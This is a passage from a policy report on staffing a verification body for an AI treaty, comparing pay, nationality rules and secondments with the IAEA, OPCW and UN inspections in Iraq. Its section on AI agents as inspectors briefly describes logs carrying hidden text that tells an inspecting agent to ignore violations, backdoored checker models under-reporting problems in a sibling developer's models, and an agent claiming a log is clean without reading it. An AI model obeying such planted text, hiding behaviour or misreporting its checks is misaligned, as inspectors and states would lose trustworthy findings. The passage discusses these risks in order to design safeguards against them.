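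UN pension rules also penalise short service. The IAEA contributes 15.8% of a staff member's pensionable pay each year, but anyone who leaves before five years gets back only their own contributions with interest. An engineer with pensionable pay of $150,000 who left after four years would forfeit nearly $95,000 in IAEA contributions. A secretariat that wanted to hire people for three or four years would need a different scheme, such as a lump sum on departure.

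Fellowships and secondments bring in people who would not join full time at any salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* page mentions guest researcher arrangements alongside ordinary federal hiring, and the UK institute takes some staff on secondment. These people usually keep a tie to their home employer, as the IAEA's cost-free experts do.

Public bodies can offer recruits access to models and computing power that universities usually can't. The UK institute promises pre-release access to several frontier models, ample compute and freedom to publish. These promises come from its own recruiting material, so they are evidence of what the institute thinks candidates want, not of how many joined for those reasons. A treaty secretariat could offer wider access, because it might be the only place where an engineer could examine models from both American and Chinese developers.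 It could offer much less freedom to publish, since inspected states would insist on confidentiality. It would also have to pay for computing. Curl notes that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, produces leading research on about $30 million of computing a year.

Some people will give up a great deal for the mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the safety of AI, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He did not leave to join a government, but a secretariat could hope to recruit people like him. However, if most of its testers had left industry because they feared AI, a company that failed a test would say that the testers had made up their minds beforehand.

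Faster hiring is probably the cheapest remedy. Technical candidates for the UK institute submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. Applicants to the EU office register in a central database and file a separate expression of interest. The Commission may then invite them to a multiple-choice test or an interview, but neither invitation commits it to offering a job.

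### Nationality

UN bodies must recruit on as wide a geographical basis as possible, and member states count how many of their nationals are hired. The US centre doesn't have to balance nationalities, but NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* advert was open only to US citizens, which excludes many of the field's researchers. The UK institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. It requires British or Commonwealth citizenship, or similar status, only for other roles.

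The EU office is the closest analogue. All its staff must be EU citizens, and there is unwritten pressure to balance 27 nationalities, which Transformer reported had slowed hiring and shrunk the pool of candidates. Siddhi Pal of the European think tank Interface said that the pool of European AI experts is very small, and that many of them move to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. The secretariat of a worldwide treaty could recruit from more countries, but most of its engineers would still come from a few of them. National representation can be uneven when skill takes priority over balance. At CERN, Italians make up 16.1% of personnel and Germans 9.3%, although Germany's economy is larger.

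Strict nationality quotas could also make it harder for an AI secretariat to hire specialists, especially testers. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 60% of qualified applicants came from the United States and China, and that the members capped each country at 15% of the staff. The secretariat would have to find 70% of its specialists among the other 40% of applicants. Chip inspectors could come from anywhere, because the secretariat could train them itself.

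### Staff with shares and job offers

People who come from AI companies often still own part of them. Departing employees usually lose their unvested shares, as Coxon did, but keep those that have vested. An inspector with $2 million of shares in a company would profit if that company passed its tests and lose money if a competitor did. Selling the shares would remove this conflict of interest, but a private company may control when its inspector can sell, either because the sale needs its permission or because the inspector has to wait for it to arrange one.

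Conflict-of-interest rules usually combine disclosure, sale of shares and recusal from decisions about a former employer. In the United States, a federal employee who works on a matter that affects their own finances may be committing a crime. The EU office's recruits will also be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. Recusal is harder in a small specialist team. If ten people can judge whether a model is dangerous and four of them used to work for its developer, the other six have to decide without the people who probably know the developer's methods best.

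Future job offers are harder to regulate than shares that staff already hold. An engineer on a three-year contract knows that the inspected companies are the most likely next employers, and so has a reason not to annoy them. The British government requires senior officials to seek approval for outside jobs for up to two years after they leave. A secretariat that banned its former testers from working in industry for a year would have to pay them for that year, or few would take the job. For staff who serve five years, a year on full pay would add 20% to the payroll.

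Official approval of a dual role may not end objections to it. Matt Clifford chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, when he joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America (Stan 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He meant to keep both posts, and a government department had reviewed the overlap and approved safeguards. Five days after joining the company, he announced his resignation as chair, under pressure from senior members of Parliament according to the Guardian, though he presented the decision as his own. His agency did not inspect AI companies. States looking for a reason to reject a finding would examine an inspector's past employment more closely.

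If SAN's account is right, the removal of Burns was the opposite mistake. A government that rejects anyone with ties to an AI company also rejects many of the people who know how frontier models work. The EU's safety unit and the UK institute both hired from the companies they test. The case also shows that governments can raise conflicts of interest selectively. In a treaty body, the director-general should hold the power to dismiss specialists over past employers, under published rules, so that one member state can't use it to remove an inspector it dislikes.

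### The payroll

Suppose a secretariat needs 200 specialists, about twice as many technical staff as the UK institute has. Their salaries would come to:

- $30 million a year at $150,000 each, which is close to what the national institutes and the UN pay now
- $100 million at $500,000
- $200 million at $1 million

The second figure exceeds the OPCW's entire 2026 budget of about $91 million, and the last is over twice that budget. None of the figures includes pensions, travel, laboratories or computing.

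Few of the staff would need such salaries, however. Paying $150,000 to each of the roughly 460 field staff estimated for a treaty covering large data centres would cost $69 million. If 50 of them were elite model testers on $1 million and the rest still earned $150,000, the total would be $111.5 million, well under the $500 million at the top of Curl's range. The politics would be harder than the funding, because members would have to approve salaries well above the director-general's own for employees whom most of their citizens would see as UN officials.

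Nobody knows whether $500,000 would be enough. The evidence from these three institutes covers pay only up to about $195,000, and at that level the UK has recruited about a hundred technical staff over roughly three years. Some people on seven-figure packages would accept half as much for more interesting work or a clearer conscience, but nobody has measured how many. A halt to frontier development would also lower the pay needed to recruit them, so present salaries are a better guide to the first two years than to the tenth.

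### AI agents as inspectors

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step, could reduce the number of specialists the secretariat needs. They could compare chip registers with sales and customs records, read code and logs for signs of an undeclared training run, and search publications and job adverts in many languages. Software already handles much of the routine work of testing models. The UK institute publishes its own testing platform, Inspect, for free, and DSIT calls it an international reference point. Agents can't count chips in a building or tell whether someone has tampered with a seal, so they would reduce the need for analysts and testers more than for travelling inspectors.

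The savings depend on whether the agents' work can be trusted. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent testing, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for checking how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. An inspecting agent could fail in the same way, for example by correctly reporting that a log is clean without having read most of it.

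A secretariat could partly measure how well the agent detects violations by planting some in sample logs and counting how many it finds. By the same arithmetic as for missing chips, if the agent finds all of 300 planted violations, the secretariat can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of violations of that kind. But a state that wanted to cheat would look for another kind, and might hide text in its logs telling the agent to ignore what it sees.

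States have another reason to distrust the agent if one of the inspected firms built it. If the firm also runs it on its own computers, it can see what the inspectors ask, work out whom they suspect, and change or withdraw the model at any time. Its engineers would also know the model's blind spots better than anyone else. The model might under-report problems in other models from the same developer, because of hidden training or shared habits. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page shows that the US government takes the possibility of hidden behaviour seriously, since the centre's tasks include looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The centre is also tasked with guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. China would be very unlikely to accept a checker that this centre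 had approved, and the US would be very unlikely to accept a Chinese one.

The secretariat could meet part of the objection by running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. This would stop the developer from watching or interfering, but it would not reveal a backdoor already in the weights. Using two agents from rival countries would help more. If each misses 10% of violations and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. Their errors are probably not fully independent, though, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and a disguise that fools one may fool the other.

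The safest use of agents is to flag suspected violations for people to confirm. A false alarm then takes up a day of an inspector's time, and no state has to accept an accusation made only by a machine. This division of work does not work for clearing a model or a training run, because the danger there is that the agents miss a violation. People would have to recheck a sample of the clean results and be skilled enough to find what the agents had missed. A secretariat with good agents would still need elite testers, though probably fewer than 200.

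## Staffing records of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates

The IAEA and the OPCW have recruited technical staff for decades, on UN-style terms and under pressure from member states that track how many of their own nationals are hired. Their vacancy notices, personnel reports and audits show how they fill posts and what they do when they can't. Neither has had to compete with employers who pay ten times as much, so their experience is a better guide to hiring chip inspectors than to hiring model testers.

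### Who may inspect

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) quotes Article VII of the agency's statute, which makes "the highest standards of efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the main criterion for hiring. The director-general must also give due regard to members' contributions and to recruiting from as many countries as possible. The same article requires the agency to keep its permanent staff to a minimum. Staff answer to the director-general and, like UN staff, may not take instructions from any government, according to the IAEA's *Professional staff* page.

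The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors must approve each staff member before they can serve as an inspector. The director-general then proposes the person to every state they would inspect, giving their name, nationality, grade and qualifications. Under the agency's model agreement, the state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and it can withdraw its acceptance later without giving a reason. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director-general can refer the matter to the Board.

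States do use their right to reject inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who, by the IAEA's account, made up about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors in the country. The agency later listed the withdrawal among the ways Iran had obstructed verification, but it could not send the inspectors back.

The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the default by treating an inspector on the OPCW's list as accepted unless a state objects in writing within 30 days. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it can't object to members of that team. An AI treaty would do better to copy this rule, since a state could not then delay an inspection by staying silent. But states could still weaken model testing by refusing inspectors in advance. The IAEA can replace a veteran with a newer inspector who still knows how to count fuel assemblies.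 If only ten people in an AI secretariat can judge whether a model is dangerous, a state that refuses three of them may determine how good the testing is.

### How many inspectors there are

The IAEA has about 800 inspectors, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a September 2026 opinion essay in The Korea Times. That is close to the size of the whole Department of Safeguards, which had around 870 staff in 2022. Only about 275 of those staff regularly went on inspections, according to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022). The others included analysts, laboratory staff, equipment engineers and programmers. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a figure of 350, which may include people who hold inspector status but rarely travel.

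The count of 275 is four years old, but it has probably not risen much. The whole agency had 1,334 regular professional posts in June 2023 and 1,335 in June 2025, and more of them were vacant in 2025.

These inspectors spend only a small part of the year in the field. In 2021 about 280 of them spent over 14,600 days there, an average of about 52 days each. Nuclear Engineering International reported a total of over 14,000 days for 2023, so the pandemic probably did not distort the 2021 figure much. Inspectors spend the rest of the year checking states' declarations, reviewing camera and satellite data, writing reports and planning the next visit.

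The IAEA's figure of 52 days per inspector affects the staffing estimate for an AI treaty that covers 500 large data centres. That estimate assumed 100 field days per inspector and four days per visit, two of them for travel, which gave 320 inspectors. If the 52 days include travel, the same 32,000 person-days would need just over 600 inspectors. If they include only days on site, the comparable workload is 16,000 person-days, which would need just over 300. The head of the department described the 2023 figure as days spent at nuclear facilities and similar locations, which suggests the lower staffing number, but the Bulletin referred more loosely to days "in the field".

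An inspectorate also needs many people who never visit a site. The IAEA's Department of Safeguards has about 3.2 staff for every travelling inspector, excluding the agency's general administration. The OPCW (2024) planned 471 fixed-term posts in its draft budget for 2025, including 103 for inspection teams. That is 4.6 posts per inspector, although the total includes translators, guards and accountants. At the IAEA's ratio, a department with 300 to 600 inspectors would have roughly 1,000 to 1,900 staff.

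The cost can be checked in the same way. The IAEA allocated about $161 million of its regular budget to safeguards in 2022, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. This comes to about $585,000 per travelling inspector. At that rate, 300 to 600 inspectors would cost about $175 million to $350 million a year, which is within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million. This estimate leaves out gifts from member states, which pay for much of the IAEA's new equipment, and any higher salaries for AI specialists.

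### Recruiting and training them

Most inspectors are mid-career professionals. Of the OPCW's 103 inspection-team posts, 64 are at grade P-3, 34 at P-4 and five at P-5. The IAEA wants a P-4 inspector to have an advanced degree and seven years of relevant experience, including three in nuclear safeguards for a state or an international body (vacancy notice *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P4)*, 2025). P-4 inspectors lead teams, take charge of complicated sites and train newer colleagues.

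New IAEA inspectors take the Introductory Course on Agency Safeguards for about three months, then learn on the job from a P-4 colleague. The agency's training officers design its courses and run some of them as projects with national support programmes, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Training Officer(P4)* notice. This system works partly because almost every state with a nuclear industry has an authority that keeps nuclear accounts, where people can gain suitable experience before the IAEA hires them. An AI secretariat could find people with comparable experience only at the national AI institutes, and its first inspectors would have no experienced colleagues to learn from.

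Hiring is slow at the IAEA, which takes six to nine months on average to process a vacancy after the application deadline. It saves some time by using one notice to fill several posts and to build a list of approved candidates for later vacancies.

The IAEA has plenty of applicants, though. It reported receiving 50,528 applications from June 2023 to June 2025, an average of 142 for each professional or senior vacancy. Even so, 199 of its 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier. The agency said budget constraints had delayed recruitment for a number of positions, so the immediate shortage was of money rather than applicants.

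The number of applications is weak evidence of applicants' quality, because the IAEA does not publish how many applicants could do the job, and it runs special searches in fields where hiring is difficult. The evidence is even weaker for an AI secretariat, because a nuclear engineer's usual alternatives are a regulator, a national laboratory or a power company, and these pay far closer to UN salaries than AI companies do. An AI secretariat could also receive 142 applications for a testing post without any from people who had worked on a frontier model.

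### Geographic balance

The IAEA measures each region's share of its staff against that region's share of the regular budget. In June 2025 the Far East was 52 people short by this standard and North America 31 short. Only 108 of the 180 member states had a national in a regular professional post. Western Europeans held 33.1% of these posts. China had 39 people, fewer than Austria (62) or Italy (44).

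Pressure from members changes who gets hired. Offers went to 41.2% of the recommended candidates from unrepresented and under-represented countries, up from 21.1% in the previous two years. The agency also reached its target of equal numbers of men and women early, and 148 of its 175 new appointees were women. With 142 applicants per vacancy, a recruiter can satisfy several such aims at once. A search for a senior model tester may produce only a handful of plausible candidates, so each further condition would be much harder to meet.

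The IAEA's way of measuring balance might suit an AI secretariat better than a fixed national cap. The United States and China together pay 45% of the agency's budget, according to The Korea Times. If they paid the same share of an AI secretariat's budget and posts were allotted in proportion to contributions, their nationals could fill up to 45% of its posts, compared with 30% under a cap of 15% per country. The secretariat could then hire more people from the two countries with the most AI engineers. But it would also depend more on nationals of the states it most needs to inspect, and smaller members might reasonably object.

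### Seven-year limits

The IAEA normally gives professional staff a three-year contract and limits their total service to seven years. It says this policy returns people to their home countries with new expertise and keeps bringing in staff with fresh knowledge. The OPCW and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear tests, also set a seven-year limit. Such limits prevent one country's nationals from occupying a senior post for decades. But staff who must leave may depend on their own government for their next job, like people on loan.

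All three allow exceptions. The CTBTO can keep people longer when it needs to retain essential expertise or institutional memory. The OPCW's members have let its director-general extend the contracts of some staff who were overseeing the destruction of chemical weapons.

The IAEA seems to make frequent exceptions to its seven-year limit. Only 83 of its 1,136 regular professional staff (7%) held a final contract in June 2025. If everyone left after exactly seven years and final contracts lasted two, the share would be about 29%. The agency also expects 277 people to reach retirement age over the next seven years. Turnover was about 11% a year between 2023 and 2025, when 249 people left, whereas a strict limit would produce at least 14%.

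If the OPCW applied the seven-year limit strictly to its 103 inspection-team posts, it would have to replace about 15 people a year, and the average inspector would have three and a half years' service. If a newcomer needs a year to become fully useful, about one inspector in seven would still be learning the job at any given time.

Counting the inspectors who leave is easier than measuring the expertise lost with them. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the ability to preserve critical institutional knowledge despite staff turnover among the safeguards department's needs for outside support. The department's managers evidently think the loss of knowledge is real, but this does not show how large it is. A proper measurement would compare how many planted errors new and experienced inspectors find in the same records.

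The limit on length of service would affect an AI secretariat's two main kinds of staff differently. A chip inspector becomes more useful with each year spent learning how a country's data centres and officials behave, so a forced departure wastes training the secretariat paid for. A tester's knowledge of models goes out of date within a year or two, so a replacement straight from industry might know more. However, each departing tester would leave with confidential knowledge of several companies' models and might take it to a competitor. It might make sense for a secretariat to let inspectors stay for a full career and hire testers for short terms, with strict rules on where they can work next.

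### Audits since 2005

Twenty years ago the main staffing worry at the IAEA was retirement. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) warned of a "looming human capital crisis" because many inspectors and safeguards managers were due to retire within five years. The agency required staff to retire at 62, and more than half of its senior inspectors would reach that age in those five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Calls for IAEA Improvements*. Fewer people were looking for nuclear jobs, and employers competed hard for them. GAO asked the State Department to work with the IAEA on changing the personnel rules that were making the problem worse. A State Department official later told GAO that members had agreed to raise the retirement age.

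The retirement crisis was largely predictable, since an agency knows its employees' ages, and a rule change could relieve it. By 2025 retirement had become an ordinary planning problem. The IAEA expected 78 of its regular professional staff to reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027, including 30 in the Department of Safeguards.

A sudden new task is harder to plan for. When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the IAEA had to verify them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a set of preliminary findings from 2016, describes the agency's plan to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions to an Iran task force, and to hire and train others. Eighteen people is about 7% of a field force of 275. The agency estimated the extra cost of verifying the agreement at about $10 million a year for 15 years. It could respond quickly because it already had experienced people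 to move. A new AI secretariat would not have them if states signed a second agreement soon after the first.

GAO's 2024 audit emphasized money and workload more than retirement. IAEA officials told the auditors that they aim to limit regular budget growth, while more nuclear power and new types of reactor will need more inspection effort. The agency is responding in part by monitoring more facilities remotely, which reduces inspectors' travel.

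The IAEA's workload has grown faster than its staff, although the difference is hard to measure well. The IAEA reports that it applied safeguards in 181 states in 2015 and 190 in 2024, an increase of 5%. This is a crude measure of workload, because a state with one research reactor counts the same as a state with dozens of power stations. Field activities stayed at just over 3,000 a year in 2023 and 2024, at more than 1,300 sites. Filled professional posts across the agency fell by 4.5% between June 2023 and June 2025, from 1,190 to 1,136. In January 2026 the safeguards department described a rising workload and ongoing budget constraints.

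A nuclear inspectorate can manage with a frozen headcount for a while, because countries build reactors slowly and announce them years ahead. Data centres go up much faster. If the number of sites covered by an AI treaty grew by 20% a year, there would be about six times as many after ten years, and the same staff could not cover them even with remote monitoring or longer hours.

### How a government lends an expert

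Member states fill some of the gap. The IAEA's January 2026 list has 23 national support programmes and one run by the European Commission. The United States, China, Russia, Japan, Brazil and South Africa all have programmes. The programmes provide money, equipment, research and people to the Department of Safeguards. The American programme gave $31 million in cash and in kind in 2022, in response to more than 100 requests from the agency. Congress funds it through the State Department, and an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State manages it, according to the laboratory's *International Safeguards Project Office*.

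Cost-free experts are the part of these programmes that matters most for staffing. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts* explains the American procedure.

1. The safeguards department identifies a defined task that its budget cannot cover and that needs a skill its own staff lack.
2. Brookhaven advertises the post to US citizens, collects applications and screens them.
3. Brookhaven sends the candidates it approves to the IAEA, which interviews them, chooses one and makes the offer.
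4. The expert moves to Vienna, generally for two years. In the most common arrangement, the expert signs an IAEA contract and the United States repays the agency the whole cost. In others, a government or a national organisation pays the expert directly, or shares the cost with the IAEA.
5. The expert agrees a detailed work plan with a supervisor at the IAEA and reports to that supervisor every quarter. The supervisor passes the reports to the office that administers the support programmes.

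A government that lends staff to the IAEA decides which posts to fund and whom the agency can interview, while the agency makes the final choice and directs the daily work. Brookhaven asks applicants not to mention any security clearance in their documents, presumably because it expects some of them to hold one.

The total number of cost-free experts is hard to establish because the IAEA's 2025 staffing report counts only professional staff on the regular budget, and member states get general information on cost-free experts through a separate portal. The report does show that 16 states have agreements to provide junior professional officers, younger recruits on similar terms, and that these states paid for 57 officers between 2023 and 2025. The agency also had 280 consultants on its regular budget in June 2025, up from 248 two years earlier.

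Governments that lend staff to the inspectorates put effort into placing people there. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, has advertised for a recruiter with ten years' experience related to finding US citizens to work in bodies such as the IAEA (*Staff Project Task Engineer*). Few governments could afford to do the same.

### The AI engineer

Brookhaven's list includes a post for an AI engineer at grade P-3. The engineer will adapt open large language models, build systems that search the IAEA's documents and cite the passages they use, and run all of this on the agency's own computers. Applicants need a degree and five years' experience with AI systems, including three in data engineering, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence Engineer* job description. The engineer reports to an IAEA team leader, and voluntary contributions pay for the post.

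By mid-November 2026 applications had closed and the IAEA was preparing an offer. The request number suggests that the agency asked for the engineer in 2025, so the process had probably taken more than ten months. A treaty body can thus obtain machine-learning skills from a single member state at UN pay, at least for one post. This is mildly encouraging for an AI secretariat, which would need dozens of such people. But the job is to apply existing models to nuclear records, which plenty of engineers can do without having trained a frontier model. The vacancy also doesn't show whether people who can elicit hidden abilities from a new model would accept the same terms.

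The OPCW wrote that it had also used voluntary contributions and revised some existing job descriptions to start studying what AI means for the chemical weapons treaty, and that it expected to put any substantial further costs into its regular budget for 2026 and 2027. Starting with voluntary contributions is sensible as long as members later agree to pay those costs.

### What borrowing gives and costs

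Borrowed experts do work that an inspectorate would otherwise leave undone. The IAEA can request a specialist for two years without creating a permanent post, and the specialist brings knowledge from a laboratory that the agency could never afford to build. The lending laboratory gains as well. Amy Larson worked for more than 25 years at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, where she ran machine-learning projects, before she became a cost-free expert in satellite imagery at the IAEA. In Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, she says she hopes to build better ties between Los Alamos and international organisations.

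When experts on loan to the IAEA finish their contracts, they may take their skills and a detailed understanding of how the inspectorate works back to the lender. A state under inspection has good reason to care about this when the lender is its rival. The best-known case of such fears is the UN's inspections in Iraq, which relied heavily on staff on loan. The loans themselves don't suggest disloyalty, and they may make the IAEA better at its job.

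WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* explains that the IAEA's policy is not to use voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries. This is the agency's main protection against donor influence. The regular budget pays for inspections, and donors support the tools, training and analysis behind them, so no government can directly pay the person who checks its rival's reactors. When the regular budget is tight, however, a donor willing to fund more inspectors is unable to do so.

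The policy works less well the more the tools shape the findings. A nuclear inspector using a camera designed by a borrowed engineer can still see whether the fuel is there, and other countries' engineers can test the camera. In model testing, the person who writes the tests and decides how hard to push the model largely determines the result. If an AI secretariat paid its inspectors from assessed contributions but borrowed its test designers, its independent staff would sign reports whose findings depended largely on those designers. To keep the same protection, it would need to employ at least the core of its testing team, at whatever salary that takes, and use borrowed experts for software, training and second opinions.

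The IAEA wrote in January 2026 that its safeguards department is exploring a fund, or a similar mechanism, to receive money, services and equipment from private companies. The department also wants to attract recruits from the technology sector. A software company probably has no reactors for the IAEA to inspect, so its donation is unlikely to create the conflict of interest that an AI secretariat would face if it accepted the same donation.

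## Borrowed and employed inspectors compared: two UN commissions in Iraq

The United Nations has used both borrowed and employed inspectors to search Iraq for the same weapons. From 1991 its Special Commission (UNSCOM) looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, mostly with experts whom governments lent and paid. Its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), employed its own staff and worked in Iraq for 16 weeks before the invasion of March 2003. UNSCOM found and destroyed far more, but many governments stopped believing it was independent. UNMOVIC kept most governments' trust, and its main finding later proved right. Staffing explains only part of these differences.

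### Experts on loan

Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the terms that ended the Gulf War, barred Iraq from exporting oil freely until it gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA took the lead on nuclear weapons, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, expected a short technical job because the embargo was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. He needed weapons experts quickly, and most of them worked for governments.

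*Rolf Ekeus* (Krasno, 1998) records how Ekéus found experts for UNSCOM. He had chaired the talks on banning chemical weapons and personally knew most of the world's chemical weapons specialists. Biologists were scarcer, and almost all of them came from six or seven countries. He could get missile experts only from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. He gave expertise priority over a spread of nationalities.

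China declined to lend missile experts, and Ekéus understood why. He said that experts who work together every day may keep their national secrets for a month or two, but then they start to compare notes. Governments and companies lending AI engineers would have the same worry.

Small core groups in New York planned each mission and asked governments for the people it needed, such as laboratory chemists, bomb-disposal specialists and medics. Each team trained in Bahrain, spent a week or two in Iraq, and returned to Bahrain to write its report. The team leader signed the conclusions, but members who disagreed were expected to record their objections in the report. That rule would suit any inspectorate with staff on loan, because it makes it harder for one country's experts to shape a finding unnoticed.

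The governments that lent inspectors usually paid for them. Hansard (1999) records that Britain's Foreign Office had supplied 286 people to the inspectors in Iraq since 1991, besides 14 of its own employees, and had paid for most of them. According to a separate answer in Hansard (1999), about 220 people from the defence ministry had served with UNSCOM. In *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (Sutterlin, 2000), UNSCOM's deputy chairman said that he too had been seconded, by the US State Department.

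The best-documented case is Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led UNSCOM's search for hidden weapons. Two months after he resigned, he described his employment to Sutterlin (1998) in *Scott Ritter*. The UN paid him from 1991 to early 1994, and the US Department of Defense paid him from July 1995. UNSCOM tried to put him back on the UN payroll at grade P-4, but new UN staffing rules prevented it. Instead, the US government had to extend his contract every six months, so it could have removed UNSCOM's most prominent investigator by letting the contract lapse.

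### What the loans made possible

Borrowing inspectors was fast. By Ekéus's account, the first chemical weapons team was in Iraq in May 1991, weeks after the resolution, whereas the IAEA takes months to fill a vacancy. Borrowing also let him change the mix of skills for each mission, which he could not have done with permanent staff.

UNSCOM's results were impressive too. Ekéus said that Iraq at first declared only about a quarter of its missile capability and some 60% of its chemical weapons, and that UNSCOM uncovered the rest. He was describing his own success, but it is well documented that UNSCOM supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent.

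Iraq's biological weapons programme is the strongest argument for secondment, because inspectors needed rare expertise to find it. For four years Iraq denied having produced biological weapons agents. UNSCOM's biologists, who included David Kelly, on loan from the British defence ministry, traced imports of far more bacterial growth medium than Iraq's hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted producing the agents in July 1995, a month before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected, so his defection can't explain that admission. Iraq admitted putting the agents into weapons only after he defected.

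Borrowed staff varied in quality, however. Ritter said that most teams were like Boy Scout excursions, with inspectors who got lost or let the Iraqis choose which documents they saw. He said that choosing team leaders by nationality sometimes had disastrous results, and that the important posts gradually went to Americans and Britons because those countries had the most serious experts. Ritter himself benefited from this shift, but his account suggests that careful selection by the core group mattered as much as borrowing.

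Borrowing staff may even have protected UNSCOM from one kind of pressure. Ritter thought Ekéus could ignore the UN secretary-general because he remained a Swedish ambassador and could return to that career whenever he liked. According to Ritter, Ekéus's successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, hoped for a permanent UN post and so was more anxious to please. Butler denied that anyone controlled him. Like borrowed staff, an international employee whose next contract depends on the organisation's head is also not fully independent.

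### Intelligence services and inspectors who reported home

Intelligence services became involved because Iraq hid equipment from inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi officials refused to let a joint IAEA and UNSCOM team into a suspected nuclear site. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw trucks leaving at the back. They drove after the convoy, and guards fired at them. Checking Iraq's declarations would clearly not be enough, and UNSCOM had no means of its own to find hidden equipment.

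American U-2 spy planes began flying over Iraq for UNSCOM in August 1991. UNSCOM chose the targets, and the pilot was formally under its command, but the United States paid the whole cost and developed the film in Washington. UNSCOM later obtained the film itself and, with American approval, took it to Israel, where analysts had long experience tracking mobile targets. According to Ritter, Ekéus was nervous about contacts with Israel and feared what would happen if they became known.

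The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran Gateway, an office in Bahrain that briefed teams before missions and debriefed them afterwards. The four governments analysed what the inspectors had seen and sent their conclusions to UNSCOM. At first the Americans showed satellite pictures only to American inspectors, but they changed this after UNSCOM staff threatened to stop using the office.

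Information therefore moved in both directions, and some of it had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Special Republican Guard protected Saddam Hussein and also helped to hide weapons, so Ritter studied how it was organised. He worked with Israeli, American and British experts, with the chairman's authority, and said it would be "extremely naive" to think the information had no value to their governments. He added that he was interested in the Guard only because Iraq used it for concealment. That may well be true, but Iraq had little reason to care about his motives when the United States wanted Saddam removed from power.

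Inspectors also reported to their own governments, although each had signed an agreement not to do so without the chairman's permission. Ekéus gave permission to those who were open about it, hoping to keep the practice within limits. Ritter considered this naive. He believed that every inspector supplied by a government briefed that government anyway, and that many from universities and industry briefed theirs too. He also alleged that Russian embassy officials in Baghdad questioned Russian inspectors during missions and passed what they learned to Iraq. But he praised two Russian colleagues, Nikita Smidovich and Igor Mitrokhin, as completely reliable, so even by his account nationality was a poor guide to loyalty.

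### Ritter's resignation and the eavesdropping reports

Ritter resigned on 26 August 1998, complaining mainly that the Security Council and the United States had stopped supporting surprise inspections, according to The Irish Times' *Weapons inspector says resignation due to US, UN failure*. *Resignation casts doubt on Iraq weapon inspections* (Usborne, 1998) reported that he also accused Britain and the United States of interfering in his work by holding inspections back. Iraq nevertheless told the Council that his departure confirmed American control of UNSCOM, in the *Letter dated 30 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (United Nations, 1998).

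Butler answered Ritter's charges the next day, calling the claim of undue American pressure "utterly false" (United Nations, *Press Briefing by UNSCOM Executive Chairman*, 1998). He said that many governments gave him their views but that he made the operational decisions. Ritter later told Sutterlin that Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, would telephone and Butler would then cancel an inspection he had approved the day before. Both men were defending their own conduct, and they agree only that American officials told Butler what they wanted.

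The more damaging reports came in 1999. In January the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraq. In March the Post reported that the Americans had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed camera pictures from monitored sites to UNSCOM's centre in Baghdad. The newspapers relied largely on unnamed officials. The State Department's spokesman said that the United States had helped UNSCOM overcome Iraqi concealment, but denied using the inspections to undermine Iraq's government.

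Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, questioned Butler about this in July, just after he had left the job. Butler admitted that:

- he had approved some technical help from intelligence services, and refused other offers that might have compromised UNSCOM
- members of his staff had leaked reports to the governments that sent them, and he was not referring to Americans

He did not confirm the eavesdropping. He said that someone might have added an extra circuit to government-supplied equipment and that others had argued this credibly, but that he did not know. He would not have approved it.

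Ritter went further in his 1999 book. A hostile review, *Endgame Solving the Iraq Problem Once and for All*, reports that he "began to understand the Iraqi point of view" when he learned how the CIA had used UNSCOM. In 2000 Ekéus said only that critics had accused his successor of taking too much American advice. But in July 2002 he told Swedish radio that the United States and other Council members had tried to use the inspections for their own purposes, including to learn about Saddam Hussein's movements.

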